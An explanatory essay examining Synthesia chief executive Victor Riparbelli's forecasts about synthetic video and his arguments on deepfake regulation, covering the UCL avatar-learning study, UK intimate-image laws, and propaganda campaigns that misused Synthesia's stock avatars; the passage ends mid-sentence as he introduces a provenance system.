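# Victor Riparbelli on deepfakes, synthetic media and AI regulation

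## Who Riparbelli is, and his forecast that synthetic video will become ordinary

Victor Riparbelli is the co-founder and chief executive of Synthesia, a London company that sells software for making videos with computer-generated presenters. A customer types a script, picks a presenter and a language, and gets a video of the presenter reading it a few minutes later. Riparbelli often speaks and writes about deepfakes and how governments should regulate AI. He expects computer-generated video to become as routine as email, wants the law to punish harmful uses without defining the technology, and thinks the European Union regulates AI badly.

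He started Synthesia in 2017, after working with the UK government on virtual and augmented reality. In an undated Samsung Next *Q&A* from about 2021, he traced the idea to Face2Face, computer scientist Matthias Niessner's early system for altering faces in video. Most people who saw it thought of fake news, but Riparbelli thought it "a good idea disguised as a bad idea". Niessner, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, became a co-founder, as did Lourdes Agapito, who according to Synthesia is a professor of 3D vision at University College London (UCL).

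The company's first product was a dubbing tool for video professionals. Its best-known result is a malaria campaign film in which David Beckham appears to speak nine languages. Riparbelli recalled in The TED AI Show's *How AI digital doppelgängers could change the way we communicate* (2024) that the tool did only moderately well because its buyers could have managed without it. The company turned to trainers, marketing managers and sales staff at large companies, who were keener because they wanted to make videos and had no practical way to do so.

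In January 2026 Synthesia raised $200 million at a valuation of $4 billion, in a round led by Google's venture arm, according to *Synthesia raises $200 million Series E at $4 billion valuation* by the company's head of corporate affairs, Voica (2026). It had already turned down a $3 billion offer from Adobe, according to VKTR's *The Synthesia London Office*. Telecompaper's summary of the 2025 accounts, *Synthesia revenue grows 94% to USD 113.2 million in 2025*, reports that revenue rose from $58.3 million to $113.2 million and that the company made a pre-tax loss of $69.9 million. Rules on labelling, moderation and liability for AI video affect what Synthesia sells, so Riparbelli has a commercial stake in the rules he discusses.

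Riparbelli's argument depends on distinguishing some terms. Synthetic media means video, images, voice or text made wholly or partly by a computer, whatever the purpose. He uses nearly the same definition in *The Future of (Synthetic) Media* (2023), an essay for Synthesia's blog, and it is broad enough to include a selfie with bunny ears added by an Instagram filter. In his arguments about law, a deepfake is AI used to impersonate someone for a harmful end. A Reddit user coined the word in 2017 from "deep learning" and "fake", and its usage varies. The essay describes the Beckham film as deepfake technology used for a good cause, and EU law defines deepfakes without reference to harm. An AI avatar is a realistic digital presenter, modelled on a real person, that speaks a typed script. Synthesia supplies ready-made avatars and also makes personal ones, with the person's consent, from three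 or four minutes of footage.

### From cameras to code

Riparbelli bases his forecast on the observation that other media have already moved onto computers. Word processors did this for text and Photoshop did it for photographs. In music, which he makes as a hobby, a laptop can now imitate the instruments and effects of a ten-million-dollar recording studio. Video lagged behind. Although phones gave most people a camera, a polished five-minute film still required a studio, a crew, actors, microphones and editing, and every translation or correction meant more of the same work. Software that generates the picture and voice from text removes the need to film and lets people correct a video by retyping a sentence.

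That lowers both the cost and the skill required. When Riparbelli announced the 2026 funding round, he said the company was founded partly on the belief that AI would bring the cost of making content "down to zero". The essay extends the point to visual effects, which until now have required a Hollywood budget and years of training.

He then expects new formats, because he thinks new ways of making media have tended to produce new kinds of media. He cites house and techno, which grew out of digital instruments and sampling, and YouTube, which grew out of cheap cameras. For synthetic video, the new format might be personalisation. A company could generate 50,000 versions of a training course, each for a different employee, which would be impossible to film. Or an online shop might send every buyer a thank-you message from a celebrity, who would license their likeness once and earn a dollar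 per sale.

In the last and boldest step of the essay's forecast, Riparbelli predicts that within 10 to 15 years one person will be able to make a Hollywood-grade film in a web browser, and Hollywood will face competition from all over the world. The page is dated November 2023, but he had already given the same 10 to 15 years in an interview with Samsung Next in about 2021. The deadline falls between 2031 and 2036 counting from the interview, or between 2033 and 2038 counting from the essay. It is too early to judge the prediction, though moving the window forward each time he repeats it makes the deadline harder to miss.

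The early steps are sound for at least one kind of video, a presenter talking to the camera, since Synthesia already sells it. They are not enough to show that video will be everywhere, because cheap production increases the supply of videos but not the time people have to watch them.

### Competing with text

Riparbelli argues that synthetic video mostly won't compete with filmed video. Companies wouldn't have hired a film crew to present a safety manual or a slide deck. Without an avatar to read the manual aloud, they would have only the written version, which he says nobody reads, so they accept a picture quality that a film studio would reject. Extrapolating from this, he expects video to become "table stakes" across the office, as email is now, and inboxes to resemble TikTok feeds, where people skip whatever doesn't hold their attention. He grants that plenty of this video will be bad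 and that senders will still need to tell a story well.

This is the most persuasive part of the forecast, because it explains why an imperfect product sold. The sales figures partly support it. eWeek's *Synthesia Secures $200M Funding at $4B Valuation* reports that more than 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, use the platform. But a company counts as a user even if it has replaced only one onboarding talk, and $113 million a year is small for a medium that is supposed to rival email.

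The argument also depends on video doing something better than text. Riparbelli told Samsung Next, without giving a source, that people remember around 10% of what they read and about 80% of what they watch. By the time of the TED interview he could cite an experiment at UCL, but its results don't support those figures.

### The University College London experiment

Li, Barry and Cukurova (2024), in *Adult learners' recall and recognition performance and affective feedback*, tested a food hygiene lesson from YouTube in four formats: the original video with its human instructor, a Synthesia video with an avatar, a plain transcript, and the same transcript falsely labelled as written by an AI. After a pilot with 100 other people, they recruited 400 working adults aged 22 to 45 through an online panel and randomly assigned each to one format. Participants took a test, studied the lesson, waited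 half an hour and took a second test. Yes-or-no questions measured recognition, and fill-in-the-blank questions measured recall. About 377 people remained after exclusions. The scores below are out of 100, adjusted for what people knew at the start.

| Format | Mean time spent (minutes) | Recognition | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 6.02 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Transcript labelled as AI-written | 6.02 | 62.8 | 56.9 |
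| Human instructor on video | 9.70 | 60.1 | 56.5 |
| AI avatar on video | 7.71 | 63.1 | 52.3 |

None of the differences in overall scores is statistically significant. Avatars did about as well as a human presenter. Readers remembered as much as viewers and finished sooner, which counts against the claim that people remember eight times as much from video.

Finding no significant difference also doesn't mean the results were the same. Individual scores varied so widely (by about 25 points, judging by the paper's residual variance) that a study with fewer than a hundred people per group could easily miss a real four-point gap in recall. The avatar group did significantly worse than at least one other group on five of the ten recall questions, and did best on one.

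Of those who watched the avatar, 77% said they would rather have the lesson as video than as text, as did 88% of those who watched the human. Riparbelli was reporting the study fairly when he told the TED AI Show that people "by far" prefer AI video to text.

His other claim from the study is wrong. He said that people finished the avatar videos faster because human speakers ramble, so viewers have to scroll back, whereas an avatar reads a concise script. Voica (2025), in *How Effective Is AI Video in Training?*, likewise credits a 20% saving in time to a "more concise format". But Li and colleagues gave both presenters the same words. The avatar video was 16% shorter, at 6 minutes 19 seconds against 7 minutes 31 for the human one, and the share of viewing time spent on pauses did not differ significantly between the two groups. So most of the saving came from faster delivery, and a few viewers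 complained that the lesson went too quickly to take in. Voica also writes that video produced significantly higher emotional engagement than text, but Li and colleagues gave their emotional questionnaire only to the two video groups, so they could not compare video with text on this measure.

Synthesia suggested the study's topic, and its engineers helped design and optimise the avatar video, while the human video was an existing YouTube clip. Any resulting bias would have favoured the avatar. UCLB's *UCL Professor Lourdes Agapito, Co-Founder of Synthesia* (2023) notes that the company also grew out of research in UCL's computer science department, though two of the study's three authors work in the university's education faculty. The paper was part of Li's doctoral work and lists no funder.

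A second experiment supports the main finding. Netland, in *When AI took over my teaching videos*, describes research at ETH Zurich comparing human-made and AI-generated teaching videos. The review *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026) reports that the study's 447 participants had equivalent test results with both kinds of video but found the human instructor's slightly more pleasant to learn from. Cukurova and Li, in *Do AI avatars teach as well as humans?*, limit their own conclusion to lecture-style videos of about seven minutes. Such videos are similar to what Synthesia's corporate customers make, but very different from a Hollywood film.

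### When avatars would become convincing

In the TED interview, from December 2024, Riparbelli thought a still frame of an avatar was already close to perfect, but movement remained a problem. When people talk, their eyebrows and hands move in time with their words, and viewers notice at once when the timing is off. Most avatar products looped real footage of a person and redrew only the lips, so after a while the head movements seemed not to match the speech. Synthesia's newer models learned whole-body movement from examples of people speaking, without animators writing rules for each muscle.

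On that basis he expected software to simulate a Zoom call "at a pretty good fidelity" within 12 months, though he acknowledged that a compressed webcam picture is a low bar. When the host asked how soon he could send his girlfriend a love letter by avatar and have her believe it, Riparbelli answered "next year". He was vaguer about when somebody would come home from work and watch an avatar talk for 18 minutes, as people now watch vloggers. He said this point, which Synthesia calls the ChatGPT moment for video, was "getting very close".

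Many viewers may already have stopped noticing synthetic video when the material was dull. Riparbelli told Samsung Next that around 80% of people in focus groups couldn't tell they were watching a synthetic video. In the UCL experiment, where nobody had told viewers about the avatar beforehand, 24% of the avatar group commented that it was distracting or uncomfortable to watch. The two figures are roughly compatible, although Li and colleagues didn't ask people whether they had spotted the avatar, so more may have noticed it without saying so.

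Much of the technology then arrived roughly when he had predicted. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generated speech and picture together in eight-second clips. OpenAI's Sora 2 followed in September and let people put their own likeness into generated scenes with sound. It is unclear whether any of this would have fooled his girlfriend. Her test is much harder than the one at UCL, where the viewers did not already know the presenter's face or manner. Veo 3's clips were also far shorter than 18 minutes. Riparbelli was right about the direction and probably about the webcam call, but there is no evidence yet for the love letter.

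### The claim that 90% of content would be synthetic

The often-repeated claim that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026 goes back to Riparbelli, but what he said was narrower. Reason's *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic* traced the figure from a New York Times article, which credited "some experts", to a report by the EU's police agency, and then to *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, a book that the political consultant Nina Schick published in August 2020. Schick had interviewed Riparbelli and paraphrased him as believing that synthetic video might make up as much as 90% of all video content in as little as three to five years.

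The forecast became broader as others repeated it. In April 2021, just after praising Synthesia, Schick told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "some experts" expected up to 90% of online audiovisual content to be synthetic by the end of the decade (Wiblin and Harris 2021, *#96*). A year later, Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) said that experts expected as much as 90% of all online content to be synthetic by 2026. Its footnote cites only Schick's book, and the passage that Reason quotes from the book doesn't contain the year 2026. Both Schick's interview and the Europol report credit experts with what began as one chief executive's forecast about video. Only the forecast about video can be attributed to Riparbelli, and only on the basis of Schick's report.

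That version of the forecast has held up poorly. Three to five years from the book's publication runs from August 2023 to August 2025. In December 2024, Riparbelli told the TED AI Show that convincing avatars were still about a year off and that the market would grow a thousandfold once they arrived. He could hardly have said so if nine in ten videos were already synthetic. The forecast can be defended in two ways, but both leave it with little meaning. "Up to 90%" covers any share from zero upwards, as Reason pointed out. And the essay defines synthetic video so widely that a face filter is enough, so a great deal of ordinary phone video would count.

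## The case for punishing harmful uses and not defining the technology

Riparbelli's very wide definition of synthetic media is central to his argument about law, although it makes his forecast imprecise. If face filters, dubbed films and fake nudes all come from the same technology, a law aimed at the technology will apply to all of them. He makes this case in *On Regulation of Synthetic Media*, an essay dated 13 October 2023 on Synthesia's blog. When Romanek interviewed him for *Synthesia AI* (2019), he already thought that fears about deepfakes were mostly overblown because most fake news relied on changing the context of existing material.

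### The steps of the argument

Riparbelli starts by pointing out that deepfakes are one use of a general technology. Voice assistants, Photoshop, FaceTime calls and social media filters use it too. By his figures, the face-swapping app Reface was producing 50 million video memes a month, and Synthesia more than 3,000 business videos a day. He worries that lawmakers who think only about impersonation will write rules that affect all of these uses.

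He then argues that nobody can clearly separate AI-generated content from edited content. A well-known "deepfake" of the American politician Nancy Pelosi was ordinary footage slowed down to make her seem drunk. Film studios have faked scenes with traditional visual effects, and people have made fake pornography in simple photo editors for decades. A phone can remove a bystander from a family photo, but hardly anyone would call the result a deepfake.

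Riparbelli also argues that these crimes predate AI. People forged letters and documents for centuries before they could fake a voice, and most countries already have laws against harassment, discrimination and fraud. He therefore wants intent-based regulation, which punishes people for what they meant to do, whatever tool they used. He says governments should update existing offences, close gaps in the law and make it easier to enforce. He also wants them to consider heavier penalties for people who use AI to fake harmful imagery, as they do for hate crimes.

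In the essay, Riparbelli expects AI to amplify spam, disinformation, fraud and harassment, and he accepts that deepfakes are already hurting people. He says American victims of online harassment can go to court only if they can afford it and endure a long case. He also wants companies to moderate content and verify identities. That recommendation covers more than harmful intent, since a company can neglect both without wishing anyone harm.

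The claim that the crimes are old is strongest for fraud. Someone who clones a finance director's voice to obtain a payment has committed fraud, so a new offence would add little. The claim is weaker for what Riparbelli calls "meddling in our democracy", because many lies about politicians are legal. Some American states therefore wrote new laws. *Synthetic media* (Verbruggen, 2023), an article for the International Bar Association, describes a Texas offence of making and sharing deepfake videos that could harm candidates, and a Californian one that applies in the 60 days before an election.

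The proposal for heavier penalties also fits badly with the rest of the argument. A judge who adds prison time for using AI has to decide what counts as AI, which is the question Riparbelli wants the law to avoid. The problem is limited because it would only come up after a conviction, and the family photo would never reach a court. But two people could harass someone with nearly identical fake images and get different sentences because one used a generative tool and the other edited photos by hand. The comparison with hate crime doesn't help much, because a hateful motive is a fact about the offender's mind, whereas AI is a tool.

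A better reason for extra punishment would be that making a fake adds to the wrong of spreading it. Australian federal law works roughly this way. The maximum sentence for transmitting a sexually explicit deepfake is six years in prison, or seven if the offender also created or altered it, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026).

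### Others who would target the harm

Several specialists share Riparbelli's dislike of rules aimed at the technology itself. Dana Green, a New York Times lawyer who chaired the bar association's media law committee, told Verbruggen that existing law already provides many remedies for abusive, fraudulent or defamatory deepfakes. Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer at WilmerHale, wanted regulation to address the effects of synthetic media. Ryan Black told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he worried more about the intent behind disinformation than about deepfake video, since a fake needn't be sophisticated to convince people, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

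Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS, made a similar point about labels on a Carnegie Council podcast in early 2024. He said the only test in many American bills was whether something was made with AI, which he thought short-sighted because almost all content now involves some. In *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025), a Lawfare podcast, Wilde, a Carnegie Endowment fellow, discussed how policy and law might take a "less technology-centric approach".

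Green and Ferraro support only part of Riparbelli's position, though, because they want the law to deal with harm rather than intent. People can do serious harm without meaning to, so *Destined to Deceive*, a Michigan Law Review article about political deepfakes, proposes judging creators and sharers by whether a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen the harm. This standard avoids both defining the technology too closely and having to prove what the creator wanted.

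### Four cases under two rules

Suppose one country makes it an offence to publish an image or video of a real person with intent to deceive, defraud or distress. Another requires a label on any image or video of a real person made or altered with AI, and fines anyone who leaves it off. China introduced a similar labelling rule in January 2023, which also requires the consent of the person shown, and Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes. The two hypothetical laws would treat Riparbelli's examples very differently.

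| Case | Law against harmful intent | Law requiring AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed-down Pelosi video | An offence, if prosecutors can prove intent to deceive | No label needed, because nobody used AI |
| Family photo with a bystander removed | Legal | Needs a label if the phone used AI |
| Training video with a consenting presenter's avatar | Legal | Needs a label |
| Sexual image made without consent | An offence only if prosecutors can prove harmful intent | Legal with a label, or without one if nobody used AI |

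The intent rule works better for the Pelosi video, because the harm came from the deception. But someone who shared the video believing it was genuine would have committed no offence. And if lawmakers extended the rule to every video meant to humiliate a politician, it would cover a lot of satire.

The labelling rule is plainly too broad in covering the family photo. The training video is less clear-cut, because the presenter agreed to it and a label prevents no obvious harm, but adding one takes little effort and some employees may want to know what they are watching.

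The sexual image is wrong because the woman shown didn't agree to it, and neither rule takes consent into account. Under the labelling rule, a man could legally publish a fake nude of a colleague if he wrote "AI-generated" underneath. Under the intent rule, he could escape punishment by saying he meant it as a joke, unless prosecutors could prove otherwise.

Consent can't replace intent as the test in every case. Pelosi didn't consent to the slowed-down video, but politicians don't consent to cartoons or critical news reports either. A general ban on altering pictures without permission might also cover the family photo. CNTI's *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes* lists intent, harm and consent as competing ways to decide what counts as a deepfake. A legislature can use different tests for different uses, such as intent for fraud and consent for sexual images.

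### What UK law has done since

Riparbelli gave an example of a legal gap, saying that sharing altered nudes of someone was "not criminal in the UK". He was broadly right about England and Wales, but Scotland's Abusive Behaviour and Sexual Harm (Scotland) Act 2016 already covered intimate photographs "whether or not the image has been altered".

The English gap came from the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015. Section 33 made it an offence to disclose a private sexual photograph without the person's consent, intending to cause them distress. Section 35 excluded images that were private and sexual only because somebody had altered or combined them. So a man who pasted his former girlfriend's face onto a pornographic photo and sent it to her employer had not committed this offence, even if he did it to humiliate her. Prosecutors could only try other laws, such as those on harassment. This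 supports Riparbelli's case against defining crimes by technique, since the exclusion depended on how the picture was made.

But the offence also depended on intent, which was a problem too. The Law Commission, the independent body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, published its review as *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022). Police had recorded at least 28,201 reports of people disclosing private sexual images between April 2015 and December 2021. The commission found that people share such images as a joke, for money, for status, in exchange for other images or for no clear reason, and that the victim suffers regardless. It also found that someone could admit sharing an image without consent and still avoid prosecution because nobody could prove why they did it.

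The commission's consultation received written responses from 354 people and organisations, and over 300 of them supported an offence that applies regardless of motive. The End Violence Against Women Coalition wrote in *Law Commission reforms would strengthen protections for women and girls online* (2022) that campaigners had long wanted the offence to be based on consent. According to the barristers' chambers 5KBW, lawyers thought the need to prove intent was an important reason for the low number of prosecutions.

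Parliament largely followed the commission's advice on sharing. Since 31 January 2024, under the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as amended, it has been an offence in England and Wales to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, unless the sharer reasonably believes that they consent. This basic offence carried up to six months in prison when it came into force. The maximum is two years if the offender meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification. Prosecutors no longer have to prove a motive for the basic offence, but they must still prove that the offender meant to share the image.

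Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, the offence covers images "made or altered by computer graphics or in any other way", so it applies whether or not the offender used AI. Parliament did not adopt Riparbelli's idea of a heavier penalty for offenders who used it.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 went further and made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Asking is an offence even if nobody makes the image. These offences came into force on 6 February 2026, after a delay. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) attributes the timing to the controversy over people using X's AI tool Grok to make sexualised edits. Neither offence requires a motive, though the accused can argue they had a reasonable excuse.

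This act also addresses Riparbelli's worry about where to draw the line, and it does so without defining AI. It applies only to images that look like a photograph or film of the person but aren't entirely genuine. Edits that add nothing intimate, such as brightening an existing nude photo, don't count as creating a fake. Riparbelli was right that defining AI would cause trouble, but lawmakers could still single out fakes by describing what they look like.

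The newest offence departs furthest from his approach. Since 29 June 2026, under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, anyone who makes or supplies a generator of fake intimate images, such as a program or online service, can face up to three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied it for that use, so the defendant need not have wanted to hurt anyone. Defendants have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. This defence is close to Riparbelli's own demand that companies take reasonable steps against misuse, except that failing to take them can now lead to prison. It is too early to judge the results, since the Home Office only published its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October.

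The offences of sharing and creating fakes depend on consent. For sharing, intent affects the maximum sentence, and technique matters very little. Bailie finds that some other countries have also made it an offence to create such images, without requiring proof of motive, and that Scotland has consulted on a similar approach.

A law student in Adelaide, Australia, was 18 when he altered a young woman's graduation photo, and the resulting pornographic images spread across several accounts on X. Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to four charges, including two of creating or altering sexual material without consent. The woman told the court that the images were fake but their impact was "painfully real". IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reports that the judge found no malicious motive and that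 the student avoided jail. If the law had required intent to cause distress, that finding might have led to an acquittal.

Riparbelli's company, Synthesia, has put more weight on consent than his essay does. In 2019 its website already called for technical safeguards to ensure that "all content created is consensual". Voica (2024), in *Gen AI apps are cloning your likeness without consent*, treats consent as the basic principle and wants governments to hold companies accountable for releasing deepfake apps without guardrails. Voica's position may not be exactly Riparbelli's, but it fits the newer British laws better than a test of intent does.

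### Offenders whom nobody can identify

Any law that punishes individuals, whether for their intent or for ignoring consent, depends on finding them. The legal scholar Mathilde Pavis told Coda Story that much deepfake abuse is anonymous, and thought platforms needed regulation to give them a reason to moderate. Riparbelli's essay says that almost all misuse comes from open-source tools. This would make offenders harder to find, because these tools have no company behind them to check users' identities.

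Labelling rules are even weaker, because a fraudster can leave the label off. Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher, complained to Verbruggen that legislation appeals to "the people who are not going to be the problem".

Britain has responded by adding duties for people who are easier to find. Besides the offence of supplying generators, the 2026 act requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), and lets courts order offenders to delete the images. These measures can make generators harder to find and limit how far the images spread, which a law about the user's intent can't do when nobody knows who the user is. They don't remove software that people have already downloaded.

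### Whether exposure educates people

Riparbelli also wants the technology to stay widely available because, he writes, making and watching AI-generated content is "the best way to educate the public at scale". He argues that people who make or receive a Synthesia video or a Reface meme learn how the technology works and become harder to fool. Synthesia's website had recommended public awareness in 2019, but the essay also treats ordinary use of the product as education.

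He offers no evidence for this, and the focus groups he described to Samsung Next count against part of it. Most of the viewers didn't notice that the video was synthetic, although they could see it once told. People can't learn much about synthetic video from a video they don't know is synthetic, so exposure will educate viewers only if someone tells them what they are seeing. This gives Riparbelli a reason to support labels.

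The claim is more plausible for people who make the videos. Anyone who has typed a script and watched an avatar read it knows that a convincing speaker may never have said the words. But knowing this doesn't let them tell whether a particular clip is fake, and it may make them doubt real ones. A person caught on camera can exploit that doubt by saying the footage is AI-generated, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

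There is some evidence that people try to dismiss real footage as fake. WITNESS runs a helpline that sends suspected deepfakes to forensic experts, and Gregory told the Carnegie Council podcast that "maybe the majority" of its cases involved this. He said that people were already using "deepfake panic" to undermine journalists in 2018. Ferraro told Verbruggen that the fake evidence people feared in court had not appeared so far, but that people had claimed real images were false. Some defendants in cases over the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol had tried that defence without success. The helpline only receives disputed material, so its cases don't show how common the problem is among the general public.

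A fair test of Riparbelli's claim would have to measure both how often people accept fake clips and how often they reject real ones. Someone who watches ten of each and calls all 20 fake will catch every fake but be right only half the time. An experiment would need to assign people at random to make synthetic videos, watch labelled ones, watch unlabelled ones or do neither, and then test them on fake and real footage. If the people who had made or watched synthetic videos caught more fakes only because they had become suspicious of everything, exposure would have made them more cynical but no better at telling fake footage from real.

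Gregory thinks people need more specific knowledge of what the tools can do. In early 2024 he would have taken a report of fake audio seriously, because cloning a voice had become easy, but he would have doubted a claim that someone had put a politician's face into footage of yesterday's riot. Such knowledge helps people believe real footage and reject fakes, but it goes out of date quickly. Sora 2 arrived less than two years later, and someone who knew synthetic video only as a presenter reading a safety manual would have had little reason to expect what it could do.

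## Misuse of Synthesia's avatars, and who should moderate and label

In late 2022 a pro-Chinese propaganda network posted two videos from an outlet called Wolf News on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. One accused the American government of answering gun violence with "empty rhetoric", and the other stressed how much the world economy needed China and the United States to cooperate. Graphika, a company that tracks influence campaigns, reported in *Deepfake It Till You Make It* in February 2023 that its researchers first took the two newsreaders for paid actors. A reverse image search then turned up the same faces in unrelated adverts, including one for freight brokers in which the man says he is an avatar. The newsreaders were "Jason" and "Anna", two of Synthesia's ready-made presenters.

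Graphika had never before seen a state-aligned campaign use video of AI-generated people. The campaign's scripts were full of grammatical errors, and none of its videos got more than 300 views. A Synthesia subscription started at $30 a month, and the company's website said that it screened all content before release and did not tolerate political material. Riparbelli told the New York Times that Synthesia took full responsibility for the lapse, according to Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes*. The company banned the customers. At the time, four people checked for violations, and they found propaganda harder to spot than hate speech or explicit content.

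Others were already copying the method. The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media* reports that Synthesia confirmed its software had produced videos supporting the military in Burkina Faso. Later that February, Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) described avatars on Venezuelan state television presenting for a fictitious channel called House of News. One story accused the opposition's interim government of mismanaging $152 million. According to The Irish Times (2023), YouTube suspended five accounts that had shared such material. Vice found one House of News video with 270,000 views and another with over 100,000, a much larger audience than Wolf News had. It remained unclear whether Nicolás Maduro's government had helped to make the videos.

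### The actors, and what they had agreed to

The faces belonged to real people, including Dan Dewhirst, a British actor who had appeared in *Prometheus*. He signed a contract with Synthesia in 2021. He worried about how much it allowed and consulted his agent, union and lawyers, and the company reassured him, according to Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face*. His avatar then played down Venezuela's economic troubles in an American accent. International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm* quotes him calling, through the actors' union Equity, for "cast iron safeguards".

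Connor Yeates was sleeping on a friend's sofa when he sold Synthesia the right to use his likeness for three years for €4,600, as ABS-CBN's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms... and regretted it* reports. His avatar promoted Ibrahim Traoré, who had taken power in Burkina Faso in a coup. Synthesia's Voica admitted in 2025 that "a few videos slipped our content moderation", according to PetaPixel's *Actors are Regretting Licensing Their Likeness to AI Companies* (2025).

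These cases expose a gap in the company's ethical rules, which Riparbelli calls the three Cs: consent, control and collaboration. Consent means Synthesia never makes an avatar of anyone without their explicit agreement. He told The TED AI Show that the company loses some publicity because this rules out funny videos of celebrities. Synthesia also checks the identity of anyone who makes a personal avatar. At a conference in 2024, he said nobody could clone a person on Synthesia from a YouTube video (Sloan, 2024, *AI platforms are grappling with a flood of user-generated content*).

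Both actors had consented to an avatar, though, and neither had seen the scripts. People who make avatars of themselves usually decide what they will say, but actors who license ready-made ones let thousands of strangers decide. Protecting those actors therefore depends on the second C, control, by which Riparbelli means content moderation. He didn't explain collaboration in the interview, but Synthesia's work with other companies on labelling standards is an example. The company has also submitted a case study to the non-profit Partnership on AI, whose summary, *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation*, describes the difficulty of moderating grey areas at scale.

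### Whether almost all misuse comes from open-source tools

In an essay for Synthesia about regulation, Riparbelli says that almost all misuse of deepfake technology comes from open-source projects such as DeepFaceLab, a free face-swapping program, rather than from commercial products. The page is dated October 2023, but he may have written it earlier, since Popular Science mentions a November 2022 post of his about regulation. Either way, the claim was on Synthesia's website after at least three propaganda campaigns had used the company's product.

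Those campaigns don't disprove Riparbelli's claim. A few dozen propaganda videos could be a tiny share of all misuse if people were making far more face-swapped pornography at home. Commercial avatars are also unusually easy to trace, because investigators can look for the same face in a public catalogue, so the known cases probably overstate the commercial share. But Riparbelli gives no figures, and there seems to be no count from 2025 or 2026 that divides misuse by type of tool. His definition of a deepfake also makes his claim easier to defend. If the word covers only impersonation, videos using Jason and Anna don't count, because neither avatar was presented as a specific real person.

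More recent evidence makes "almost all" hard to defend. People made sexualised images with Grok, a commercial product. The avatar of Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, also came from a commercial product. Lee licensed his face to a different company, then found his avatar playing a doctor on TikTok and Instagram and recommending lemon balm tea for weight loss. OpenAI's Sora is commercial too. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) notes that services for removing Sora's visible watermark soon appeared, and that the version for software developers added neither a watermark nor provenance data. Open-source tools may still cause much of the harm, but commercial ones clearly cause a good deal too.

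### Stricter rules on news

Synthesia responded mainly by restricting news content. By July 2024, only news organisations with an enterprise subscription, the top tier for large customers, could make it, according to GZERO Media (2024). "We're not a marketplace of ideas," Voica said, explaining the company's general approach.

Riparbelli was more regretful in the TED interview. He said that NGOs and citizen journalists had been making "great content", but that the company found it too difficult to manage. The rule excludes small publishers who may have done nothing wrong. But a state broadcaster could presumably qualify as a news organisation, so Synthesia would need another reason to refuse it.

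He justified the caution with a story about a customer's video on a divisive subject. A big newspaper treated the video as propaganda, but Synthesia checked its facts and found them all correct. He conceded that the video might have presented them in a way meant to persuade people, but said all communication does this. He named neither the subject nor the newspaper, so nobody else can judge whether the criticism was fair.

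A fact-check can't settle whether a video is propaganda. A presenter could read out ten accurate statistics about American gun deaths, posing as an anchor for a news channel that doesn't exist, on behalf of a government that hides its involvement. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, but the video would still deceive viewers about who is speaking. Moderators can miss this if they look only at the script. They would need to know who the customer is and where the video will appear.

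Strict rules also suit Synthesia's business. Its technology chief, Peter Hill, said corporate customers put their brands on these videos and don't want to be near anything "unintended or otherwise illegal" (Lake, 2025, *Deepfakes gave AI a bad rap but the tech has real uses*). A company that mostly sells training videos loses little by refusing political ones, but one whose customers were campaigners or satirists would lose far more. Synthesia's experience therefore doesn't show that every toolmaker could afford the same policy.

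### The comparison with Microsoft Word

Riparbelli says Synthesia moderates at the point of creation, so its software blocks forbidden content from being made. He told The TED AI Show that this is strange, because nobody expects PowerPoint to block a slide about doing something horrible, and nobody blamed Microsoft when a school shooter wrote a manifesto in Word. He said people have always seen harmful content as the responsibility of the platform that distributes it. Yet he thinks society should be "extra careful" when a technology is new, and that "maybe in 10, 15 years" people will take a different view of how to govern it.

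The two halves are consistent if the caution is a temporary response to uncertainty. A toolmaker might restrict its product until it knows how people will abuse it, then relax the rules. But Riparbelli doesn't say what would have to change first. He also forecasts that within roughly the same period, one person with a web browser will be able to make a Hollywood-grade film, so the restrictions would loosen just as the tools became much more effective for deceiving people. The passage of time alone wouldn't justify that, but it might be reasonable if viewers had learned to doubt video or could easily check its origin.

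The comparison with Word also leaves out what Synthesia supplies. Word gives a writer a blank page, and typing a manifesto in it doesn't make the manifesto more believable. Synthesia gave the makers of Wolf News two professional-looking presenters, and its computers produced the finished videos. It had also made promises to the actors about how it would use their faces. Microsoft has no comparable relationship with anyone harmed by a Word document. The analogy works better when customers use avatars of themselves, because they supply both the face and the words.

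His history is also too simple. American law has largely shielded platforms from liability for what users post since 1996, so "always" is an exaggeration if he means legal responsibility. Relying on distributors also wouldn't have worked in Venezuela. YouTube could suspend accounts, but state television was itself a distributor and had no reason to take the videos down, so only Synthesia could have stopped them before broadcast. With Wolf News, the weakness was the opposite one, because Synthesia's screening failed and the platforms were the next chance to catch the videos. Both cases support moderating videos when they are made and again when they are distributed, which is close to what Riparbelli practises, but they give little support to relaxing the checks when videos are made.

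### A register of the world's content

Moderation can't catch everything, so Riparbelli also wants viewers to be able to check where a video came from. He expects people to start from the assumption that everything online is fiction, much as they already doubt an anonymous tweet announcing a world war, and thinks this will be "a good thing". In the TED interview he outlined a system that would let them work backwards from that doubt:

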